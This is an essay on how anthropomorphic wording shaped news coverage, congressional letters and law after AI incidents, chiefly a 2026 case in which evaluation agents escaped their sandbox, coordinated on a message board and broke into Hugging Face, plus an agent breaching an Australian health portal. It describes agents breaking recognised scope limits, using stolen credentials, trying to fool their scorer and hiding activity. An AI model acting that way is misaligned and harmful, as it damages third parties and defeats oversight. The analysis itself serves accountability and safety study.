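A story from June 2023 helps separate the effect of anthropomorphic wording from the effect of a false report. At a conference in London that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, described a drone trained in a simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missiles. The drone scored points for each missile site it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. In Hamilton's account, the drone therefore killed the operator, and after further training penalized this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it.

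The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary of the talk. On 1 June, the news site *Vice* ran the story under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", and outlets around the world repeated it. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said he had been describing a thought experiment that the Air Force had never run, though he considered the outcome plausible. *Vice* corrected its article and changed the headline.

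The story explains reward hacking well as a thought experiment. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them.

| What the drone does | Score at first | Score after a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

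The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the penalty fails. The drone no longer gains points by escaping the operator's orders in one way, but it still can in another. A better score would give no points for destroying a site that the operator had ruled out. Training could then favour obedience, whether or not the drone has anything that should be called a wish.

The story could have appeared in at least four forms:

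| | Human wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| **As an event** | A drone went rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test. | In a simulated test, a faulty score led a drone program to attack its operator. |
| **As a thought experiment** | An officer imagined a drone that kills its operator to get more points. | An officer explained how a faulty score could lead a drone program to attack its operator. |

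Both versions in the top row are false. The plainer one might have been more convincing because it sounds like a technical finding. The human version in the bottom row is accurate and conveys the essential point about the score. Most of the damage therefore came from reporting an imagined case as real, and Hamilton had made that mistake in his own account before any journalist wrote about it.

The wording probably did some harm of its own. "Goes rogue" suggests a machine that has stopped following its instructions, but the imagined drone did what its scoring system rewarded. A reader who remembered only the headline would look for ways to keep drones loyal rather than check how they are scored. The phrase may also have helped the story spread, though nobody appears to have measured how many people saw it or how many of them later saw the correction.

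Describing a system in human terms can also make a missing experiment harder to notice. In Hamilton's account of a drone simulation that never took place, the system "started realising" that the operator stood in its way, which sounds complete without any technical detail. To explain the same behaviour in terms of training, a reporter would have had to find out whether the simulation included an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, how often it had attacked them by chance, and how many rounds of training it took for the attacks to become common, none of which the Air Force could have answered.

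## How the 2026 Hugging Face incident was described

News reports in July 2026 used the phrase "goes rogue" for OpenAI's models, which had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model repository, during a test of their hacking skills. *Vice* had earlier used the same phrase about a drone that never existed. Within days, reporters and experts were describing the break-in in ways that could not all be right. Investigators published detailed findings five weeks later, so each description can now be checked against facts that nobody outside OpenAI had in July.

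### The events

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In a typical task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use it to obtain a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it made them less likely than usual to refuse hacking requests. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

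| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after a short pause |
| 8 July | Agents in separate tests begin exchanging messages and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |
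| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a group of independent investigators publish their findings |

The independent investigators were two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data.

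### "Went rogue"

Several news organisations attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, wrote for the German broadcaster DW that OpenAI had "said" its model went rogue, and the American newspaper *The Hill* wrote that OpenAI had "revealed" this. NPR's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, also implied that the company was shifting responsibility to its models.

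OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not contain the word. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had looked for secret information they could use to "cheat the evaluation". It also acknowledged deliberately leaving some safeguards off. People who read only the news reports could have thought the company had described a rebellion.

The phrase "went rogue" often appeared in the titles of articles that contradicted it. In *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, Nolan (2026) wrote for *Fortune* that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. NYU's *What Went Wrong* is subtitled "How an OpenAI Model Went Rogue", but in it the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that AI models pursue their assigned goals by any available means unless their developers train them not to.

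"Rogue" was accurate in the sense of "out of control". In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the attack as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". But "rogue" also suggests a machine with purposes of its own, and CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) strengthened that suggestion by adding that the model had hacked the company "on its own".

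The agents' notes contain little sign that they had purposes of their own. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer (the program they expected to grade their work) or direct access to it, which is what someone trying to pass a test would want. The agents worked hard to fool the scorer but rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. OpenAI also found that giving them the instructions and supporting software used in its public products could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. Those changes would probably not have had such a large effect if the agents had a settled wish to attack other companies.

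Even so, some agents took on goals that nobody had assigned. They ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. One wrote "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", meaning it was now working for the group. Calling the agents "rogue" exaggerates what happened, because the group still aimed to pass the test, but saying that every agent kept to its assigned goal is too simple.

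Headlines about "the model" going rogue also left out how many agents took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and only about 700 attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents active on the shared message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in. This is consistent with Vaid's experiments on copied cheating, and it suggests that contact with other agents mattered a great deal, which a reader who imagines a single machine would not think to ask about.

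### "It did what it was asked"

Many security experts rejected the word "rogue" and said the model had followed instructions. "The model here was doing what it was asked," said Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security. Alan Woodward, another security expert, said, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Mogull (2026) put it more strongly in the title of an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that if there was a failure, "it isn't that the AI wanted to hack something".

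These descriptions correctly trace the goal to OpenAI, which had told its models to hack and had made them less likely to refuse. Readers who understand this will ask what OpenAI was testing and how, which is more useful than asking why the machine turned against its makers.

However, the task had limits, and the agents broke them. ExploitGym's published prompts name the program to attack and the flaw to use, and state that getting in by an unrelated method does not count. Some commentators pointed this out before the August reports and argued that the models had broken the letter and the spirit of their instructions. Wijk and colleagues later confirmed that OpenAI's instructions restricted the agents to a particular flaw.

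Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged the problem but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

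These notes contradict Fortune's (2026) claim on 29 July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and might not have considered its work cheating. The article also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's description has held up better, though an agent can avoid causing damage and still know that it is hacking. At least one agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it went on using stolen credentials.

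Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, gave a more careful version of the obedience argument. He told Nolan that the model had followed its goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". He thus distinguished the goal from the permitted means, which Stamos and Woodward did not do in their short quotations. His description fits most of what the agents did, but not the behavior of those that gave up their own chances in order to help others.

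A GovTech news report explained, without technical language, that people had asked the AI to demonstrate its hacking abilities in a controlled environment, but that it had no authority to steal credentials or a competitor's information. The report also used the phrase "rogue hacking AI", though it gave readers the facts they needed to see what was wrong with that description.

### A careless company

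Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, blamed "OpenAI's sloppiness". In his account, a language model suggested an odd but rational plan, and the software connected to it carried out the plan without a person checking it first. Newport thought nothing had gone rogue and that the agents had shown no surprising new ability. He cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings about a "breakaway hacking incident" as it raced to catch up with Anthropic.

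Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related criticism in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. She told Booth (2026) that OpenAI's test environment had never been truly sealed off, and she compared the technology industry's idea of safety unfavourably with that of nuclear power plants.

Later disclosures supported this description. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the most important one. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert connected unusual activity to an ExploitGym test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face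 only a week after it happened.

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that the models' capability had changed. Saxe and Newport could both be right about the company, since a normal practice becomes careless once the models are powerful enough to make it dangerous. But they disagree about whether the models had become more dangerous, and OpenAI's findings support Saxe, because the agents discovered several flaws that the makers of the affected software had not known about.

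Newport's explanation of the agents' behaviour is weaker than his criticism of the company. He attributed the behaviour to the general unpredictability of language models, but the August reports showed clear patterns. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

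Such patterns suggest remedies that the word "unpredictable" does not. OpenAI has since said it is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A reader who blames only carelessness would expect tighter security around the test and might not think of changing what the agents learn.

Newport's account of one model and one plan also leaves out how agents influenced each other. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent decided that it should not harm real systems without authorisation and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on.

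A more cynical description was that OpenAI wanted to show off. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a critic who thought the announcement let OpenAI display a "frightening capability" while looking responsible. Companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, and the phrase "unprecedented cyber incident" probably didn't hurt OpenAI's reputation for capability. But a publicity stunt is a poor explanation for the attack, because Hugging Face had reported it to the police before learning who was responsible, and OpenAI later published evidence of its own mistakes and paused some of its training.

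### Cheating, reward hacking and misalignment

OpenAI's July statement led many people to describe the attack as cheating. Booth wrote in *Time* that the models "were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test". In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the model had carried out the attack to cheat "by stealing the answers".

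"Cheating" was a fair description in that the agents knew the limits of the task and broke them. The story about stolen answers was less accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of contacting each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read a record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They therefore spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

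This correction is uncertain. The AI model that classified the agents' reasons judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues warn that they had not checked the classifications carefully and that these motives were often hard to tell apart. In its own technical report, published the same day, OpenAI still wrote that the agents had "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

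The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have received full marks without attacking anyone. According to OpenAI, this work brought "no improvement on evaluation score". Booth was therefore mistaken in saying that the stolen information had helped the models score higher, though this was a natural conclusion from what OpenAI had disclosed by then.

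The attack did not raise the agents' scores, so it was at most a failed attempt at reward hacking. OpenAI still used the term in August and illustrated it with the boat race. The comparison could mislead readers because, unlike the agent that steered the boat, these agents wrote at length about rules and graders and gained nothing.

The best reason for using the term comes from the research model's training. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original anyway, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents became more likely over time to probe their surroundings in ways the task did not allow. OpenAI concluded that reinforcing this behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

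Because OpenAI's training had actively rewarded some of the behaviour, Cappos's explanation needs revising. He had said that models use any available means unless someone trains them not to, which suggests that OpenAI had only failed to train against the behaviour. OpenAI had not intended to reward it, just as it had not intended to reward mentions of goblins. However, a summary that mentioned only the training would omit the agents' reasoning about the scorer, which explains why they kept going after they had the right flags.

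A few people had come close to this explanation in July. Nolan wrote that researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, and quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said that models "often explicitly circumvent or break the rules given to them by users". The commentators who had examined ExploitGym's prompts argued that the models were gaming their grader to get a higher apparent score. They cited OpenAI and Apollo Research's work on models that favour their grader, but admitted they were guessing because they had not seen the instructions OpenAI used.

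OpenAI's other main term was "misaligned", which it applied to actions that conflicted with the goals of the assigned tasks. One of its researchers, Micah Carroll, had said in response to the July announcement that "misalignment risks are going to be a key concern going forward", in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. The word usefully conveys that something was wrong with the models' behaviour without implying malice. But it covers everything from a flattering chatbot to an attack on another company, so it needs to be used alongside a description of the event.

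OpenAI also described the attack as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description is reasonable for the scale of the attack but less so for the kind of behaviour, because the same technical report calls reward hacking a common problem and describes agents leaving their test environment in May and June. An OpenAI employee had already told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

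### How well the descriptions anticipated the evidence

The table compares what a reader could reasonably have expected from four of these descriptions with the findings that investigators published in August. The comparison depends on which findings the table includes.

| August finding | "Went rogue" | "Did what it was asked" | Careless company | Gaming the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits | Expected | Unexpected | No prediction | Expected |
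| Most of them wanted to learn about the scorer | Unexpected | No prediction | No prediction | Expected |
| Training had rewarded similar behaviour | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Expected |
| Staff had seen warning signs since May | No prediction | No prediction | Expected | No prediction |
| Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others | Partly expected | Unexpected | No prediction | Unexpected |

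The best description was that the agents were gaming their grader, although it would not have led anyone to expect agents to sacrifice their own scores. It also leaves out OpenAI's role, which Newport's description covers. The two descriptions are compatible, and a journalist could have combined them in July: "OpenAI told its models to break into test programs by a set route. They attacked another company instead, apparently for a better score, after OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards." The journalist would have needed to add that this assumes OpenAI used prompts like the published ones.

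According to Forlini, OpenAI had still not published the exact prompt in August. Wijk and colleagues described the instructions, but their description does not show whether OpenAI explicitly prohibited attacks on outside systems or only told the agents that other methods would fail. An explicit prohibition would make "cheated" a stronger charge, but even without one, the agents' notes show that many of them understood the limit.

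The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, because the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. A rise in such behaviour during training does not prove that the rewards caused the attack. To test whether they did, OpenAI could train a similar model without rewarding those shortcuts and give it the same impossible tasks.

The evidence about what the agents knew also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They examined only 10 to 30 transcripts to judge whether agents understood that their actions were unintended. The quotations establish that some agents recognised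 the limits, but they are weaker evidence of how many did.

A single incident can show how descriptions conflict, sometimes within one article, and which of them fit the facts that emerged later, but not how often "rogue" or "cheated" would mislead in other cases. As with the drone story, the wording did not cause every error. Willison's claim about stolen answers, for example, followed OpenAI's own early account.

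The coverage also provides little evidence of what readers believed. Newport received more emails about this incident than about any other recent AI story, which suggests that it worried people, but those who write to an author are not typical readers. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample whether OpenAI had told its models to attack Hugging Face, whether the models knew it was off limits, or what the company should change. Without those answers, we cannot tell whether people who read "went rogue" understood the incident any worse than those who read "did what it was asked".

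## What anthropomorphic wording does in investigations and law

Letters that several American politicians sent to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack show what they wanted done about agents that some of them called "rogue". Critics of such words would expect the politicians to blame the agents for the company's decisions, look for malice where the incentives were at fault, and overstate what the agents could do. Plain wording could cause the opposite mistake, by making a danger that will return look like a bug that is already fixed.

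### How "rogue" might help the company

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who focus on how the agents behaved risk helping OpenAI defend itself. Under negligence law, a company is generally liable for harm that it should have foreseen and could have prevented with reasonable care. If an investigator begins by asking why the agents acted strangely, OpenAI can reply that their behaviour was new and nobody could have expected it. That reply is harder to make if the investigator begins by asking what the staff knew and who let the test continue.

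Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the attack as a series of management decisions. They count 64 days from OpenAI's first warning, on 26 May, to 29 July, when it found one last copy of a model still running. On 5 July, for example, an alert revealed that unauthorised users had administrator control of the internal tool that the agents were using as a message board. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests two days later, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues call such failures "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary lapses in safeguards that a company can be held responsible for.

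Brookings explains how the same shift can happen in a policy document. The phrase "AI makes a decision" merges two events, the system producing an output and an institution acting on it. Saying that a system "decided" makes responsibility look less certain than saying that a company tested and released a product with known limits. Brookings adds that technology firms have a commercial reason to call their products intelligent or autonomous, which can draw scrutiny away from their business practices. Forrester's *Gone Rogue?* makes the complaint about malice, attributing earlier cases of models refusing shutdown and lying to testers to flawed training incentives and ambiguous instructions.

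The argument about blame is persuasive as advice on where an investigation should start, but Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they say that a model's outputs do not reflect any knowledge or agency of its own. Some agents wrote in their notes that Hugging Face was off limits, and an investigator can say so without excusing OpenAI. A dog's owner does not escape liability by showing that the dog is vicious, and an owner who already knew that it bites is in a worse position. OpenAI had watched agents leave their test environment since May, and its own technical report calls reward hacking a common problem. Evidence about what the agents tended to do therefore also helps show what OpenAI should have foreseen.

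Non-anthropomorphic words such as "unprecedented" and "outlier", both of which OpenAI used, are more useful than anthropomorphic ones to a company that wants to claim it was surprised. OpenAI's first statement did not contain "rogue", so the criticism that the company's vocabulary shaped the debate applies better to "misaligned".

### What the politicians asked OpenAI

The first letter came from Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, who lead a House subcommittee on cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Ten days later Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, and 28 other members of Congress sent 23 questions (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Casar wrote again in September to complain about the answers (Casar, 2026).

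Two senators followed on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, wrote "with serious alarm". Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *Scoop* quote his letter.

| Letter | Words used for the agents | What the questions are about | What the writer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
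| Ogles and Ramirez, 31 July | "escaping", "autonomously attacking" | How OpenAI secures and monitors its tests | A briefing |
| Casar and 28 others, 10 August | "rogue", "cheat", "in defiance of human commands" | OpenAI's knowledge, monitoring and safeguards, and the agents' goal and scoring | Logs, hearings, a full investigation and federal rules |
| Casar, 2 September | "recognized their conduct was out of bounds" | Questions that OpenAI had not answered | Full answers and future findings |
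| Blumenthal, 9 September | "rogue" (eight times), "cheat", "sacrifice" | What OpenAI knew, disclosed and let auditors see | Answers and mandatory independent audits |
| Hawley, 9 September | "going rogue" | Decisions by OpenAI's leaders | Internal documents and answers to 16 questions |

None of these writers excuses OpenAI. Blumenthal refers repeatedly to a "rogue operation", yet all seven of his numbered questions ask OpenAI to account for its agents' activities or its own decisions. He asks how the company failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that its agents had posted on public websites, why it limited the independent investigators to a short period of data, and when its safety committee learned of the breaches. He also usually writes "OpenAI's A.I. agents" or "its A.I. agents", which links the agents to the company. Hawley called the company's handling of the test "reckless". He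 also asked "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", treating a rogue machine as a reason to find a responsible person.

The letters are therefore evidence against the claim that the word "rogue" stops legislators from holding a company to account. This evidence is weak, because legislators writing to a chief executive can only request what a chief executive can provide, and they cannot summon a model to a hearing. They also had staff and detailed reports to draw on, unlike someone who has seen only a headline. We also cannot infer from the letters how a court or jury would interpret the word.

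Plainer wording led to similar demands. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) uses institutional wording, announcing a subpoena about the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Casar's office used both plainer and anthropomorphic wording on the same day. Its press release, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), describes a model that "exploited a security vulnerability to access the Internet without permission", while the letter it announces mentions a "rogue AI model".

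The politicians' omissions are more informative. Someone who understood the attack as an attempt at reward hacking would want to know how OpenAI scored the test and what its training had rewarded. Of these letters, only Casar's two ask for the "scoring incentives", though for Hawley this judgment rests on the passages in press reports. Casar's first letter also asks what goal the agents had, why they acquired it, and whether OpenAI had seen agents "cheat, game, or defeat" other tests. The word "cheat" may have helped, because it implies a test and so leads naturally to questions about how the test worked. Blumenthal did not ask about scoring or training. By September he may have thought that the published reports had covered these topics, but Casar pointed out that neither report included the prompt or the scoring incentives.

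In their letters, Blumenthal and Casar also probably misread the independent investigation they relied on. Blumenthal writes that the agents were concerned "about being caught" and planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Casar writes that they faked records and tried to alter logs "to avoid detection". But the investigation found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer, not people, and the passage Blumenthal cites is about how they extracted information about the scorer. Readers of either letter would picture a conspiracy against OpenAI's staff and ask for more safeguards. If they knew that the agents were worried about the scorer, they would also ask whether OpenAI could have rewarded the agents for reporting that a task was impossible.

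Blumenthal's account has some basis. He also cites researchers who found that agents had communicated through an abandoned German website and used anonymity tools to hide their activity. An agent that has learned to fool a grader might well fool a human monitor by the same methods.

Treating the agents as purposeful also prompted some good questions that someone who saw the attack as a software fault would have had little reason to ask. Blumenthal asks whether technical changes to OpenAI's newer model, Astra, will make its reasoning harder to oversee. Casar and his colleagues ask whether any model left instructions for later models to find, and whether the models in the test had the same training to refuse harmful requests as those OpenAI sells.

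A few proposals went far beyond the test. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders's stated reason was that the heads of AI companies themselves admit they do not fully understand the technology, though critics could see the bill as the result of imagining machines in revolt. Hawley similarly quoted AI researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Casar, who asked the most exact questions about scoring, agreed to sponsor the House version of Sanders's bill, which suggests that a politician can understand the specific fault and still want a much broader remedy.

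### A bug report and a rogue agent in Australia

A case in Australia shows how plain wording can play down an incident. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

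On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about a "security vulnerability". OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. It sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. They then spent several days checking that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

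The email was accurate, and the agency's staff responded sensibly to what looked like a security flaw in their server. But fixing the flaw would not deal with the agent's tendency to look for another one. Just before it entered the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. The address OpenAI sent the email to probably caused more of the delay than the email's wording did. Still, an email that began "One of our AI agents broke into your server" might have reached a minister sooner.

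Once ministers knew of the breach, their language became much stronger. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a government release about "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". That wording suggests espionage, but the portal held aggregate statistics, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

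Marles used a better image, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He said the data had sat behind a fence that was not particularly high, and that the agent "scaled the fence" and "wasn't asked to". This is anthropomorphic, but it still conveys that the barrier was weak and that the agent got past it without orders from OpenAI.

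Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angry at OpenAI for telling the government so late, and said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company. The inquiry, led by the prime minister's department (PM&C), had a plainer title than the press release: *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. One of its 18 recommendations was to consider making companies report AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", within a set time. The response also included studying a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

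A "failure to prevent" offence suits cases where an AI agent does something its owner did not want. In Britain, a company is guilty of such an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. To convict the company, prosecutors have to show that the briber did wrong. A similar law for AI could describe an agent's conduct in strong terms and still place the duty to prevent it on the developer.

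Meanwhile, the government had picked up the word "misaligned" from the company. OpenAI announced a framework for disclosing "misalignment" in mid-September, Marles used the term a week later, and by November it was in the recommendations. Nguyen and colleagues might regard this as proof of the company's influence, though researchers had used the word for years and the government was using it to put a new duty on companies. The word "rogue" did not prompt Australia's plans, because the prime minister had already announced national AI laws in August, weeks before he learned of the breach (Albanese, *Press conference*).

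### Why a company cannot simply blame its machine

Calling a human agent "rogue" can have legal consequences. *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying* (2026), an article from the American law firm Venable, explains that when human agents exceed their authority, the company they act for may still be bound by what they did if it led outsiders to believe they had permission. The agents can also be liable themselves, so a court can divide liability between them and the company or shift it from one to the other.

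An employee's motive can also matter. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who leaked his colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a grudge and not his employer's business. By that logic, a company would have a better excuse if it said its AI agent "went rogue" than if it said the agent "cheated on the test", because an agent that cheats is still trying to do what the company asked, though by forbidden means. But an AI agent is not an employee and has no money, so a court that shifted liability to it would leave the victim with nothing.

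Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a state bill, reports that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers. This was a small claim in a tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and a wrong answer about fares is much simpler than a cyberattack.

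California has since written the principle into law. Under California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The committee wrote in its analysis that it knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully.

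A rule like AB 316 limits the effect of a misleading word. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not use the agents' independence as a defence, even if everyone in the courtroom, including the judge, said that the agents "went rogue". The law also affects how a jury would divide the blame. In Joo's experiment, describing an AI as a person raised the AI's share of a fixed total of blame and lowered the company's. AB 316 lets a defendant present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", and software is presumably neither. Jurors who privately thought the agents were 10% to blame would then have to assign that 10% to a person or entity that could pay damages.

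Opponents of the bill helped create a gap in this protection. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might prevent a company from presenting any evidence about how its AI had behaved. In September 2025, senators amended it to clarify what evidence companies could still present (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). The final text allows evidence about causation and about whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by blaming its agents, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what they would do.

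A law article, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, predicts that AI developers will argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was novel or obscure. It objects that this argument misallocates responsibility. In the Hugging Face case, a court might ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen 700 agents attacking that particular company, or only that agents which had already left their test environment might do so again. The second question is much easier to answer, and the answer depends on the alerts that Nguyen and colleagues list. Which question the court asks could affect the outcome more than the use of "rogue" instead of another adjective.

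AB 316 also covers only civil cases in one state. It does not make negligence easier for a victim to prove, and it has no effect on newspapers, congressional hearings or companies' public statements, where the wording itself still has to avoid misleading people.

### Advice for drafters and journalists

Brookings wants laws to use operational verbs, such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank", and to keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effect. It also wants drafters to name everyone involved. Instead of writing that "AI verifies identity", they could specify that a particular contractor uses a particular developer's face-matching program with a set threshold for a match.

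Specific wording works well in contracts, where each side needs to know what counts as failure. Brookings contrasts an instruction that a system must "see an apple" with one that defines the image conditions and the permitted error. A contract that forbids a coding agent to "cheat" is vague in the same way as the first instruction. The buyer could instead require the supplier to keep some tests hidden from the agent and report its results on both the hidden and visible tests. If the agent passed 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the supplier would have to explain the difference, and nobody would need to determine what the agent knew.

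The advice is harder to apply to agents that act over many steps. None of Brookings' verbs describes taking a stolen password and using it on another company's server. A drafter can find plain verbs for that, but a duty to report only unauthorised access would not cover an agent that rewrites its own tests. A duty to report "misaligned behaviour" would cover both, but it would leave companies to decide what the term includes.

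An opinion article in Undark (2026) proposes that operators define an "authority envelope", meaning limits on what an agent may do, to whom and where. A law could then require reports of any action outside it. Casar already takes this approach in one of his questions, which asks how often in the past year a model acted "outside its authorized boundary", such as by obtaining credentials that OpenAI had not issued or disabling monitoring. This wording is useful because it doesn't imply a wish, a grudge or a one-off fault. But it depends on someone having set sensible limits beforehand. The agent that rewrote the shop's test had not exceeded any limits, because the company had given it access to the file.

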